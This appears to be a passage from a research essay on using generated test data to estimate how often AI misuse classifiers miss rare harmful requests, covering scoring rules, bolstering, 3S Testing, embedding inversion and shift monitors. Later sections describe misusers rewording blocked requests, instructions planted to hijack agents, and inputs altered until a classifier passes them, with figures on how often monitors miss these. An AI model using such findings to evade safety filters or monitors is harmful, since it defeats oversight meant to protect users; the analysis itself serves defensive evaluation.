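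### What a score can miss in the tail

Gaussian mixtures and kernel density estimates allow another kind of check, because they give every possible input a density. The tester can set aside some real examples and see how well the fitted density predicted them. A *scoring rule* turns this into a number by giving the model a penalty for each real value that occurs. The rule is *proper* if, on average over real values, no other model gets a lower penalty than the true distribution. One example is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density at the real value. Another is the continuous ranked probability score,

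CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the model's probability of a value up to x, and the term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the real value y is at most x and 0 otherwise.

Proper scores are the standard way to compare predicted distributions. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) recommend them for recent neural models of tables. They point out that the choice of score can change which imperfect model ranks first, even though the true distribution does best on average under every strictly proper score.

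Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably detect a wrong tail. They show that if some distribution has a heavier tail than the true distribution, then for any margin, however small, there is a model whose tail differs fundamentally from the true tail but whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible one.

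The model is a mixture, (1 − λ)G + λF, with a tiny share λ of the heavy-tailed distribution. Write S(A, B) for the average penalty of model A when the real values come from B. Properness implies that the mixture's penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most

λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the excess shrinks to nothing as λ does. The tail does not follow. The mixture's probability of exceeding x, divided by that of G, is

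(1 − λ) + λ · P_F(X > x) / P_G(X > x).

If F has the heavier tail, the last ratio grows without limit as x increases. Far enough out, nearly all the mixture's probability comes from F, however small F's share of the mixture is.

In the theorem the model's tail is too heavy, but a Gaussian generator's tail is more likely to be too light. The same algebra covers that case. If the real data follow the mixture and the generator is G alone, the generator's penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most λ · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]. Suppose G is a standard normal, F is the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, and λ is one in a thousand. Real values above six standard deviations are then about a thousand times as common as generated ones, but the generator's average logarithmic score, about 1.42, is at most 0.0002 worse than the best possible.

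The theorem concerns expected scores, so it would apply even with unlimited data. It is limited to properties that depend only on the limit of the tail, such as the largest possible value or the tail index, which describes how fast the probability of ever larger values falls. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care about less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile, and that scores handle these better. The theorem shows that a good average score for the generator is no evidence about the far tail. It does not show that a miss rate is impossible to measure, because a miss rate is a plain average over harmful inputs.

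Some similarity scores are more sensitive to a lost cluster than others. The logarithmic penalty can be very large for a real request where the generator's density is close to zero. If the cluster lies ten standard deviations from the nearest component, each of its requests gets an extra penalty of about 50. Five such requests among 10,000 raise the average by only 0.025, but a tester who sorts the real requests by penalty would find them near the top of the list, provided that the set-aside data contain them.

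### Scores and measures made for tails

A similarity check can also give the tail more weight. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes several ways to do this for outcomes with severe consequences, such as dangerous weather. The simplest is to multiply the integrand of the CRPS by a weight that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. These weighted scores are still proper, so the theorem applies to them too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sets of several scores used together.

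They also show the problem in practice, with 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. One statistical correction of these forecasts assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and another assumed a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavy one. The logistic version was badly wrong about heavy rain, but its average CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the forecast with the worse tail.

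Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, in two parts. The tester picks a high threshold and compares how often real values exceed it with how often the model predicts they will, then checks whether the model correctly predicts how far they exceed it. The tester repeats both checks at higher and higher thresholds. For a generator with one fixed distribution, Allen and colleagues prove that the first check is enough in the limit, where the share of real values beyond the threshold divided by the share of generated values beyond it has to approach 1.

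This check did separate the two rainfall models. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, the logistic version failed tests of both parts with p-values of practically zero, while the other version had p-values between 0.01 and 0.83. The higher threshold is at about the 99.5th percentile, with roughly 400 real observations above it. A set of 100 misuse requests would have an average of only 0.5 requests above the same percentile, which is too few for this check.

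Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, offer a partial way round the theorem. They score only the k largest real values, each divided by the (k+1)th largest. Because this threshold rises as the sample grows, the score comes to depend on the limit of the tail, which a fixed threshold does not guarantee. They prove that such scores can distinguish between different tail indices. The method is for single variables with heavy tails, such as insurance claims, and k must be small enough to stay in the tail but large enough to average out chance. One special case is the Hill estimator, a classical estimate of the tail index. With the top ten of 100 misuse requests, its standard error would be about a third of the index.

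Gu and colleagues list further measures for rare events. The table applies some of them to the 100 real misuse requests, with the cutoff for "extreme" at the 95th percentile:

| Measure | What it compares | What 100 misuse requests provide |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence above a threshold | Real and generated densities in the tail | Five values from which to estimate a density |
| Tail Wasserstein distance | Real and generated quantiles above a threshold | Five real quantiles |
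| Extremal correlation | How often a second feature is extreme when the first one is | An estimate that can only be a multiple of 20% |
| Mean squared logarithmic error in the tail | The largest real values with the largest generated ones, in order | Five pairs, or a single pair at the 99th percentile |

They warn that the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes unstable if the generator gives almost no probability to part of the real tail, and they consider the Wasserstein distance more robust. That instability is partly an advantage for finding a lost cluster, because it comes from the places the generator has left out.

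Another of their measures, the coverage rate, is the share of generated examples that meet a stated condition for being extreme. In their example, the condition is a wind speed above the 99th percentile, and they interpret a coverage rate of 8% as a sign that the model produces too few extremes. That makes sense for a generator meant to supply extra extreme cases for training. But in a test set meant to represent all wind speeds, 8% would be eight times the real share of 1%. A tester who borrows this measure should therefore compare the result with the real share.

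All of these measures also require a definition of which inputs count as rare. For rainfall or delays, the rare values are the large ones. But the five misuse requests could have ordinary values on every feature and be unusual only in their combination of values, in which case no cutoff on a single feature would pick them out. Once someone has recognised the disguise, they can simply count such requests and find five in the real data and none in the generated data.

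## When does generated test data give a better estimate than the real data alone?

A similarity check cannot show that a generator is right about a small group, but the real data may also be a poor guide to that group. With five real requests, the only miss rates a tester can measure are multiples of 20%. If the true rate is 16%, about 42% of five-request samples contain no misses, and the classifier looks perfect. A generator that is somewhat wrong could still give a closer estimate than the five real requests.

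### A noisy estimate or a biased one

The usual yardstick for an estimate is its mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Counting misses among n real cases has no bias, provided the cases are a random sample of the group. With a true miss rate of m, its mean squared error is

m(1 − m) / n.

For a generated test set of M cases, it is roughly

b² + v + m(1 − m) / M.

Here b is the bias due to the generator's assumptions, and v is the variance that arises because a different real sample would give a different fit. Only the last term, the simulation noise, shrinks as the tester draws more examples. Generating examples adds assumptions to the data but no observations, so ten million draws only give a very precise value for the miss rate under the fitted model.

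The generated test set therefore gives a better estimate if b² + v is smaller than m(1 − m)/n. At a true miss rate of 10%, counting is typically off by 13 percentage points with 5 real cases, 3 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000. A crude generator may have an error below 13 points, but only a very good one will have an error below 1 point. The tester can also calculate the counting error from the formula, but can't determine the size of b from the generated data.

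Suppose a classifier flags requests whose score exceeds a threshold, and misuse scores have a standard deviation of 1. In one group of misuse requests, the average score is 1 above the threshold, so the classifier misses 16% of them. If the tester has five requests from this group, counting misses gives a typical error of 16 percentage points. The tester could instead generate test data from a normal distribution, taking its average from the five requests and its standard deviation from the rest of the misuse. If the group has the same spread as other misuse, the resulting estimates average 18%, with a typical error of 11 points, which is about as good as counting misses among ten real requests. van Breugel and colleagues illustrate this benefit with a similar example.

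An analyst who treated 10,000 of these generated requests as real would report a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7 points, but that interval would contain the true miss rate in only about 5% of samples. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes work that found the same fault in standard analyses of synthetic data. The estimates were biased and the confidence intervals badly miscalibrated, because the usual formulas don't account for error in estimating the distribution.

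Now suppose the five requests are variations on a single disguise. Their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 and an average 0.5 below the threshold. The classifier misses 99.4% of such requests, so all five requests in a sample will be misses 97% of the time. The generator still uses the borrowed standard deviation of 1, so it gives a miss rate of about 69%. That estimate is about 30 points too low, even though it varies by only about 3 points from sample to sample.

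In this case, someone could spot the problem by looking at the five scores, because scores with a standard deviation of 1 lie that close together in only about 3 samples out of 1,000. A mixture with ten features or a neural network relies on many such assumptions at once, and five cases are too few to test them all.

### Smoothing the real cases

For a kernel generator, we can calculate the result of an infinitely large generated test set. Each real misuse request xᵢ contributes the probability that the classifier misses a random point from the bump around it:

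estimated miss rate = (1/n) Σᵢ P(f(xᵢ + hz) = 0).

The kernel estimate of the miss rate depends only on the real requests, the classifier and the bandwidth h. If the classifier's boundary is flat and a request lies a distance dᵢ inside the flagged region, the request contributes Φ(−dᵢ/h), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the classifier catches all five requests in a sample, and they lie 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 3 bandwidths inside the boundary. They contribute 31%, 16%, 16%, 2% and 0.1%, so the estimated miss rate is their average, 13%, although the classifier missed none of them. Counting narrowly caught requests as partial misses makes the estimate vary less between samples. Whether 13% is closer to the truth than 0% depends on whether real requests vary across the boundary as much as the bandwidth implies.

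Braga-Neto and Dougherty introduced this method in 2004 as *bolstered error estimation*, for classifiers with so little data that people have to test them on their training examples. In *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* (2021), Ghane and Braga-Neto measured its bias and variance on simulated data. They drew 20 to 100 examples from two Gaussian classes with ten features, four of them noise, and trained four kinds of classifier. They repeated this 200 times for each setting and approximated each classifier's true error with 5,000 fresh examples.

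Testing on the training data made the classifiers look far too good when samples were small. Bolstering removed much of this bias for support vector machines and decision trees, and its estimates varied less than those from cross-validation or the bootstrap. Its overall error was also lower, except for a nearest-neighbour classifier, where it stayed biased. Spreading a kernel only over the correctly classified points worked better for that classifier. The journal version of *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* recommends this variant for very complex, overfitting classifiers in general.

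These good results are a little surprising, since kernel methods have so much trouble with ten features. Ghane and Braga-Neto set the bandwidth so that the median length of a random step equals the average distance between an example and its nearest neighbour in the same class. For 100 examples with ten independent features, this gives a bandwidth of about 0.8 standard deviations, even wider than the 0.67 from Silverman's rule. The wide kernels probably did little harm because the classes were two large clouds, and a step along the boundary between them doesn't change the classifier's decision. Kernels that are too wide usually make a bolstered estimate pessimistic, but in a small blind spot like the cluster in the running example they would make it optimistic.

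For images of handwritten digits, Ghane and Braga-Neto gave each of the 784 pixels its own kernel bandwidth, because round kernels tend to perform poorly in very high dimensions. They then scaled all the bandwidths by a constant to remove most of the remaining bias.

They also define a version for independent test data, but their experiments use only training data. A safety team with held-out requests already has an unbiased count, so bolstering would add some bias and help only if it reduced the variance by more. The reported improvement over testing on training data does not apply here.

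In *Smoothed Bootstrap and Statistical Data Cloning for Classifier Evaluation*, Shakhnarovich, El-Yaniv and Baram drew new data sets from kernel density estimates fitted to between 14 and 100 examples. In 24 of 28 experiments, the best of their new estimators had a lower error than the best of the older ones, mainly because of lower variance. But nobody can know in advance which estimator will be best, so a fairer comparison is between one bootstrap method and the same method with smoothing. Smoothing did better in 12 of 20 simulated experiments, which is close to even, and in 7 of 8 on real data.

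Brun, Xu and Dougherty found in *Which Is Better* (2007) that bolstering and other methods that use the full sample led to tighter upper bounds on a classifier's error than holding out part of the data for testing. Part of that advantage comes from training the classifier on more data, and that part disappears if the classifier already exists. In their experiment with data from 295 breast-cancer patients, they treated a kernel density estimate as the true distribution and set its kernel widths by the bolstering rule. This probably favoured bolstering, because the distribution then satisfied the method's main assumption.

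### The evidence from 3S Testing

The most direct evidence on generated test sets for small groups comes from van Breugel and colleagues' experiments with their method, 3S Testing. They fitted a generator, CTGAN, to the real test set. Their five data sets cover income, Covid-19, hospital care, banking and drug use, and the groups are defined by race, ethnicity, region or employment status. To find a classifier's true accuracy on each group, they used a large real data set that neither the classifier nor the generator had seen. They reported using 8,400 examples to train the classifier, 2,100 to test it and 19,600 for this reference set, and repeated the experiment with ten different test sets.

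For small groups, the generated test sets gave accuracy estimates that were closer to the reference and varied less than those from the real test set. In the most quoted result, for groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the estimated accuracy was off by 11.90 percentage points with generated data and 20.29 with the real test set, averaged over three kinds of classifier.

I would not treat the difference between these two numbers as the benefit of generation, because something besides sampling noise must have added to the real test set's error. van Breugel and colleagues scored only intersections with at least 100 examples. An accuracy measured on 100 cases has a standard error of at most 5 points, so sampling noise alone would give an average absolute error of at most 4 points. Even if the cut-off applied to the reference set, which would leave about ten test cases in the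 smallest intersections, noise would account for only about 13 points.

The paper's results for single groups are easier to interpret. An appendix covers five racial groups in the income data and seven kinds of classifier. For random forests and bagging, estimates from the real test set were off by 9 to 10 percentage points even on the largest group, where about 1,800 cases should keep the noise near 1 point. The main chart for single groups uses a random forest, so it may have the same problem. The real and first generated columns below therefore show averages over the other five classifiers, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate comparison of generators.

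| Share of the data | Real test cases (approximate) | Error, real test set | Error, generator fitted to the classifier's training data | Error, generator fitted to the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 9% | 190 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 17.6 |
| 3% | 60 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The real test set's errors are about as large as sampling noise would produce. When the generator was fitted to the training data, real test data gave better estimates for the two larger groups and generated data for the three smaller ones, so the break-even point was between 60 and 190 cases. This is good evidence that a generator can reduce noise by more than it adds bias. But the generator was fitted to four times as many real examples as the test set contained, so some of its advantage came from the extra observations rather than from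 borrowing information.

In the last column, the generator used only the test set and still gave good estimates for the small groups. But its estimate for the group with 9% of the data was off by 17.6 points, about six times the error of the real test set. Of the three generators that van Breugel and colleagues compared, this one had the best similarity scores, including a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.03, where 0 means identical distributions. They recommend choosing generators by such scores, and doing so here selects the best of the three. The scores did not reveal the error for this group, though, and without a reference set a tester would not have known which of the five estimates to distrust.

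They also tried adding the generated examples to the real ones. For the largest group, this reduced the average error from 6.8 to 3.1 points, still worse than using the real test set alone. For the smallest groups it made almost no difference, because the generated examples far outnumbered the real ones. (Methods that use real labels to correct a generated estimate work differently.)

In another experiment, each group was the neighbourhood of a single person. The generated data gave an average error of 8 to 9 points, compared with 15 to 18 for the ten nearest real cases. The worst errors among ten such neighbourhoods were still large, at 26 to 50 points with generated data and 50 to 60 with real data.

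Generated data can also help when the mix of cases changes. van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on American prostate-cancer patients and gave it the distribution of a few features among British patients. Its estimates of accuracy on British patients were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 for estimates from the American test set, or 18.0 after resampling that set to match those features. This works if the other features depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries, an assumption that failed when only one feature was known.

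### How far these results apply to rare misses

The experiments measure accuracy over both classes, but a miss rate uses only the positive cases. If a fifth of the 20 cases in a small group are positive, the group's miss rate is based on four cases. This makes the estimate from real data noisier, which leaves more room for generated data to improve on it, but there are also fewer positive cases for fitting the generator.

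A bigger difference is that van Breugel and colleagues chose the groups in advance, so they could generate more members of each. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) makes a similar comparison for medical time series, again with groups defined by demographic labels. The five requests in the running example form an unlabelled cluster, so an evaluator can't direct the generator to produce more like them.

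Other work by some of the same researchers seems to suggest the opposite. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained classifiers on data from CTGAN and tested them on real Covid-19 patients. The classifiers did about as well overall as one trained on real data, but worse for most minority groups. The researchers expect generators to be least accurate where there are few examples.

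The two findings can both be true because synthetic data is compared with a different real-data alternative in each. A classifier trained on real data is hard to beat because it can use thousands of examples, including those outside the group, but a real test of a small group may have only about 20 cases. The generator's error on a small group can therefore be too large for training and still smaller than the noise in a real test. The table above also shows that generators are not always worst on the smallest groups.

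*Synthetic Data, Real Errors* also shows that generated test data can badly inflate an estimate. Classifiers trained and tested on data from the same generator had an average AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.738 on real data. They had learned the generator's mistakes, and the test data contained the same mistakes. Increasing the generated data from 500 to 20,000 examples made the overestimate worse for complex classifiers. A classifier trained on real data avoids this problem if the generator is fitted to different examples.

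Miss rates also depend on the classifier's threshold, which can make a generated test less reliable. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes a Covid-19 classifier tested on 16,761 real image slices and as many generated ones. At the default threshold of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 2.5 points lower on the generated images. With a threshold of 0.24, chosen on real validation data, the gap fell to 1.3 points. Choosing the threshold on the generated images would have given 0.09. A safety team that used generated requests to set its filter's threshold could therefore choose a different value than it would have with real requests.

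In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on a classifier's true error that combine a small labelled sample with synthetic data, and use them to select synthetic examples for testing. Their method gave more accurate estimates than existing methods on simulated and tabular data. But these bounds, too, depend strongly on the generator's quality, which is hard to establish for a rare group.

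### Ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

3S Testing includes intervals meant to show how far its estimates can be trusted. The tester trains K generators on the same data from different random starting points and computes the classifier's accuracy on each generator's output. The estimate is the average of these accuracies, and the interval extends two standard deviations to either side. Van Breugel and colleagues tested the intervals with 20 random splits of the data. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals from the real test set and contained the reference accuracy more often.

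The bootstrap is a weak baseline for small groups. If the classifier catches all five real requests in a group, every bootstrap sample also contains no misses, so the interval has zero width. The exact Clopper–Pearson method would put the miss rate below 45% at 95% confidence, which is imprecise but valid. Comparing the ensemble with this kind of interval would have been a harder test.

For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the ensemble's intervals were 10 to 20 percentage points wide. Van Breugel and colleagues consider intervals this wide unhelpful and advise collecting more data. The intervals also seem too narrow for so few cases, since an exact two-sided interval for five cases with no misses runs from 0% to 52%. The extra precision comes from the generator's assumptions, which the ensemble does not test.

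If every generator in the ensemble makes the same error, their estimates agree and the interval misses the true value. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, which introduced these ensembles, acknowledges that they only crudely approximate the real uncertainty and that their generators may share systematic errors. All the generators are also trained on the same real data, so the spread between their estimates mostly reflects randomness in training rather than which real cases the tester happened to collect.

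This kind of ensemble would be almost useless for the two simple generators. A kernel density estimate has no random starting point, so fitting it ten times to the same data gives ten identical generators and an interval of zero width, apart from simulation noise. A Gaussian mixture varies only if its random starts lead to different solutions. To get a meaningful spread, the tester would have to resample the real data before each fit. Resampling reflects some of the sampling variation, but a cluster with no requests in the original sample will have none in the resampled sets either.

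## Do misuse requests fit the assumptions of these generators?

Mixture and kernel models produce vectors of numbers, but a safety classifier takes text as input. The models also assume that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones, but people who want to misuse an AI model reword requests that a filter blocks. Either mismatch could spoil a generated test set, even if the generator fitted its data perfectly.

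### Generating embeddings instead of text

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and similar texts usually get similar embeddings. A tester could embed the labelled requests, fit a mixture to the embeddings and sample new embeddings from it. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) does this with added noise for privacy. It uses the samples only to train a small neural network, which it tests on embeddings of real examples.

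Some safety classifiers work directly on such vectors. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini take the model's internal activations as input, so a tester could feed one a sampled activation vector. However, this would test only the probe and skip the layers that turn words into a vector. A disguise may succeed because those layers place a harmful request among harmless ones. If the labelled data contain no request disguised in that way, nothing in the data would lead the generator to put a misuse vector there.

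Deployed systems also have stages that need the request's text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a language model that acts as a second classifier. If the probe misses 1% of harmful requests and the second classifier wrongly clears 5% of the rest, the system misses about 6%. Testing with sampled activations could measure only the probe's 1%. A reviewer also cannot read a sampled vector to check whether its label is right.

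Embeddings also have far more dimensions than the ten features of the running example. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies four safety classifiers whose embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. At 768 dimensions, a single component with a full covariance has about 296,000 parameters, and 100 misuse requests leave at least 669 directions with no variance. A kernel generator does no better, because Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.99 standard deviations, which makes each random step about 70% as long as the typical distance between two unrelated requests.

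Most of that step goes in directions where real texts barely differ. For two of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (4,096 dimensions) and ShieldGemma (3,584), Leong found that 32 directions hold 82% to 91% of the variance. If the noise is equally wide in every direction, only about 1% of its variance falls in those 32. The rest pushes the vector away from the region where real embeddings lie, and the result may match no possible text. The tester could fit the generator in only the 32 main directions, but would then probably drop any direction in which just five of 10,000 requests stand out, because it adds little to the total variance.

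### Turning the vectors back into text

Researchers can approximately recover a text from its embedding alone, a task that *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) calls embedding inversion. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes how a widely used method, Vec2Text, does this. One model guesses a text from the embedding. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the target and rewrites the guess, repeating this until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

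The method assumes that each vector came from an original text. A sampled vector did not, and because texts are discrete and the vector space is continuous, it will almost never exactly match the embedding of any text. The inverter returns a text whose embedding is nearby, if it can find one. The test set therefore depends on which texts the inverter tends to produce as well as on the fitted density, and checking the vectors would not reveal the inverter's effect.

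Every sample from a kernel generator is a real embedding with added noise, which makes it harder to decode into text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains one network to remove noise from embeddings and others to decode the result. This is useful for studying privacy but not for producing new test cases, because perfect noise removal would return the real request that the generator started from.

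Others have used inversion to make training data. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) turns noisy cluster centres into text, one text per cluster. For a set of Yelp reviews, it paraphrases each text five times to get about 3,000 texts. The researchers report a remaining performance gap and suspect that a better inverter could close it. *inversedMixup* (2026) decodes points between two real embeddings into new sentences. These results suggest that a tester could turn sampled vectors into readable requests, but they do not show that a classifier would miss synthetic and real requests at the same rate.

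### Generating features or scores instead

A tester could avoid embeddings by describing each request with a few hand-made features, as in the running example. The generators are best suited to data like these, but they would produce only feature values, and the real classifier needs text. A harmful and a harmless request can have the same length, the same share of technical words and the same values for eight other features. The tester would have to train a second classifier on the features and test that instead, and its miss rate could be very different from the real classifier's.

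The tester could instead model the classifier's scores, which a mixture can describe easily because they are single numbers. The tester fits one component to the scores of harmless requests and another to those of misuse, then calculates how much of the misuse component lies below the threshold. This may give a good estimate of near misses, but it fails for requests that the classifier does not recognise at all, because they score like harmless ones. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a released classifier passed all 19 attack bundles in one test, giving each a score of at least 0.991 for the harmless label.

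In the running example, the five disguised requests would probably get scores like those of the 9,900 harmless ones. A mixture fitted without labels would count them as harmless and put the miss rate near 2%. Correct labels would place them in the misuse class, but someone has to find them first. A company that looks for misuse only among the requests its filter flags will never label the ones the filter misses.

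### When blocked users change their wording

Misuse changes in response to a filter. Suppose that each month, a tenth of the misuse that the company's filter blocks returns in the disguise that the filter misses. The disguised share of misuse then rises from 5% to 14%, 23% and 30% over three months, and the true miss rate rises from 6.9% to 16%, 24% and 32%. A generator that reproduced the original data perfectly would still give a miss rate of 6.9%.

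An ordinary shift in the data could make a classifier look better or worse. When people react to the filter, their misuse shifts towards whatever it misses, so the old estimate of the miss rate will tend to be too low. A real test set from before the change has the same problem. The company can replace the test set or refit the generator, but both require newer requests that someone has labelled. Leong notes that labels usually do not arrive in real time in deployed safety systems, so a classifier can get worse for days or weeks before anyone notices.

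Leong therefore tested whether a monitor could detect a shift without labels. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. Leong ran every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

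In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. The other runs failed because of false alarms, since every shifted stream eventually set off the monitor. The average delay with the shorter window was about 40 prompts, but it varied with the classifier and the kind of shift. Paraphrased prompts took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the two smaller classifiers and 70 to 86 with the two larger ones.

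These figures offer limited reassurance because the streams switched from all harmless to mostly harmful prompts, a large change in the mix of classes, and the experiment did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. In a separate simulation, the monitor caught shifted prompts in 80% of runs only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, the lowest that Leong tried, but needed more than 900 prompts to do so. If misuse is 1% of traffic, even a complete change in how people word misuse requests affects only 1% of the stream.

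Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. For 22 inputs that someone had altered until one classifier passed them, the monitor on that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

The same study shows that a statistical guarantee can fail after a shift. Leong added a layer to each classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, designed to contain the true label 90% of the time. The sets contained it 88% to 91.5% of the time before the shift, but only 17.5% to 39.5% of the time on paraphrased harmful prompts. Rewording is only part of the reason, because the examples used to calibrate the layer were all harmless and the shifted ones were all labelled harmful. The drop therefore shows that the 90% applied only to data like the calibration set, but its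 size does not measure how much paraphrasing raises a miss rate.

Leong also tried to repair the coverage by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new prompts. This recovered 39 points for one classifier and at most 1.5 for the other three. For those three, a simple model could separate the old embeddings from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimal weight. A tester trying to update a generator by reweighting its old data could run into the same problem.

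### Detectors of hijacked agents

The most detailed recent evidence on transfer between data sets concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. This threat differs from a user asking for help with something harmful, but detectors for the two have a similar problem with rare cases.

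Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 agent sessions that a language model had generated. One detector is a logistic regression that uses counts of each tool plus ten features such as the number of calls. Its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections, is 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is therefore

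0.771 × 0.02 / (0.771 × 0.02 + 0.192 × 0.98) = 0.076,

or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

The precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but easily mistaken for attacks. Its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A generated test set would therefore have to reproduce the mix of harmless sessions as well as the mix of attacks. A company can set the base rate in the formula afterwards, but it cannot correct in the same way for a cluster of hard negatives that the generator failed to reproduce.

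To test transfer, they ran the trained detectors on AgentDojo, which has recorded sessions from several commercial models. They also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself:

| What the detector reads | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-made features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
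| The same features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The features and the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All values are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although each could learn to detect attacks in AgentDojo when trained on it.

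For the detector that reads the full text, the cause seems to be how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the language model wrote attacked and harmless sessions from different templates. The word "2026" appears in 74% of harmless training sessions and in under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in nearly every attack. A detector can get an almost perfect score on either benchmark by learning such patterns. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, and Abbasi and colleagues say their study design cannot separate these causes.

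The result matters for any generator fitted to a single collection of labelled examples. A mixture fitted to AgentDrift would at best reproduce the high scores in the table's first column, since it would also learn the traces of the templates. It would have passed every similarity check against AgentDrift, but those checks could not have predicted the scores in the second column.

One detector, a released monitor called AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It prompts a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and the researchers trained it on neither benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with an open model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its developer, Meta, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these figures may be somewhat too high. With the open model and the monitor's own decision rule, its precision at a 2% attack rate would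 be only 0.096.

Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the evaluations did not test the detector on a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Recall at low false-alarm rates

A filter for millions of users has to keep false alarms rare, often below 1%. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harmful content classifiers catch under that limit. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe, either immediately or after written reasoning. With reasoning and the default threshold, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms,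 it caught 13.8%. Without reasoning, it was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at the same limit.

They trace the difference to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even for texts the classifier got wrong. At a strict threshold, a safe text with a score of 0.99 is hard to tell apart from an unsafe one. This also makes the scores harder to model, because the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the highest-scoring 1% of safe texts. A generator that produced too few high-scoring safe texts would put the threshold too low, and the filter would raise more false alarms in use than in the test.

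The differences between test sets were even larger than the effect of reasoning. With reasoning off and a 1% false alarm rate, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model used without fine-tuning, caught 94.9% of unsafe texts in one public test set and 7.4% in another. Synthetic data from a generator fitted to one of those sets would reproduce that set's result. These models are now old, though, and current classifiers may do much better.

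*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) finds similar variation among detectors of malicious prompts. One released detector flagged 99.8% of the study's attacks, but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts. When a language model acted as a judge, its detection rate on one kind of attack ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. According to Abbasi and colleagues, Fomin also found that testing on the same mix of data sets used in training overstated the AUC by 8 to 16.5 points, compared with testing on a data set left out of training. A generated test set has the same weakness if the tester fits it to data from the same sources as the training data.

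### How developers test misuse classifiers

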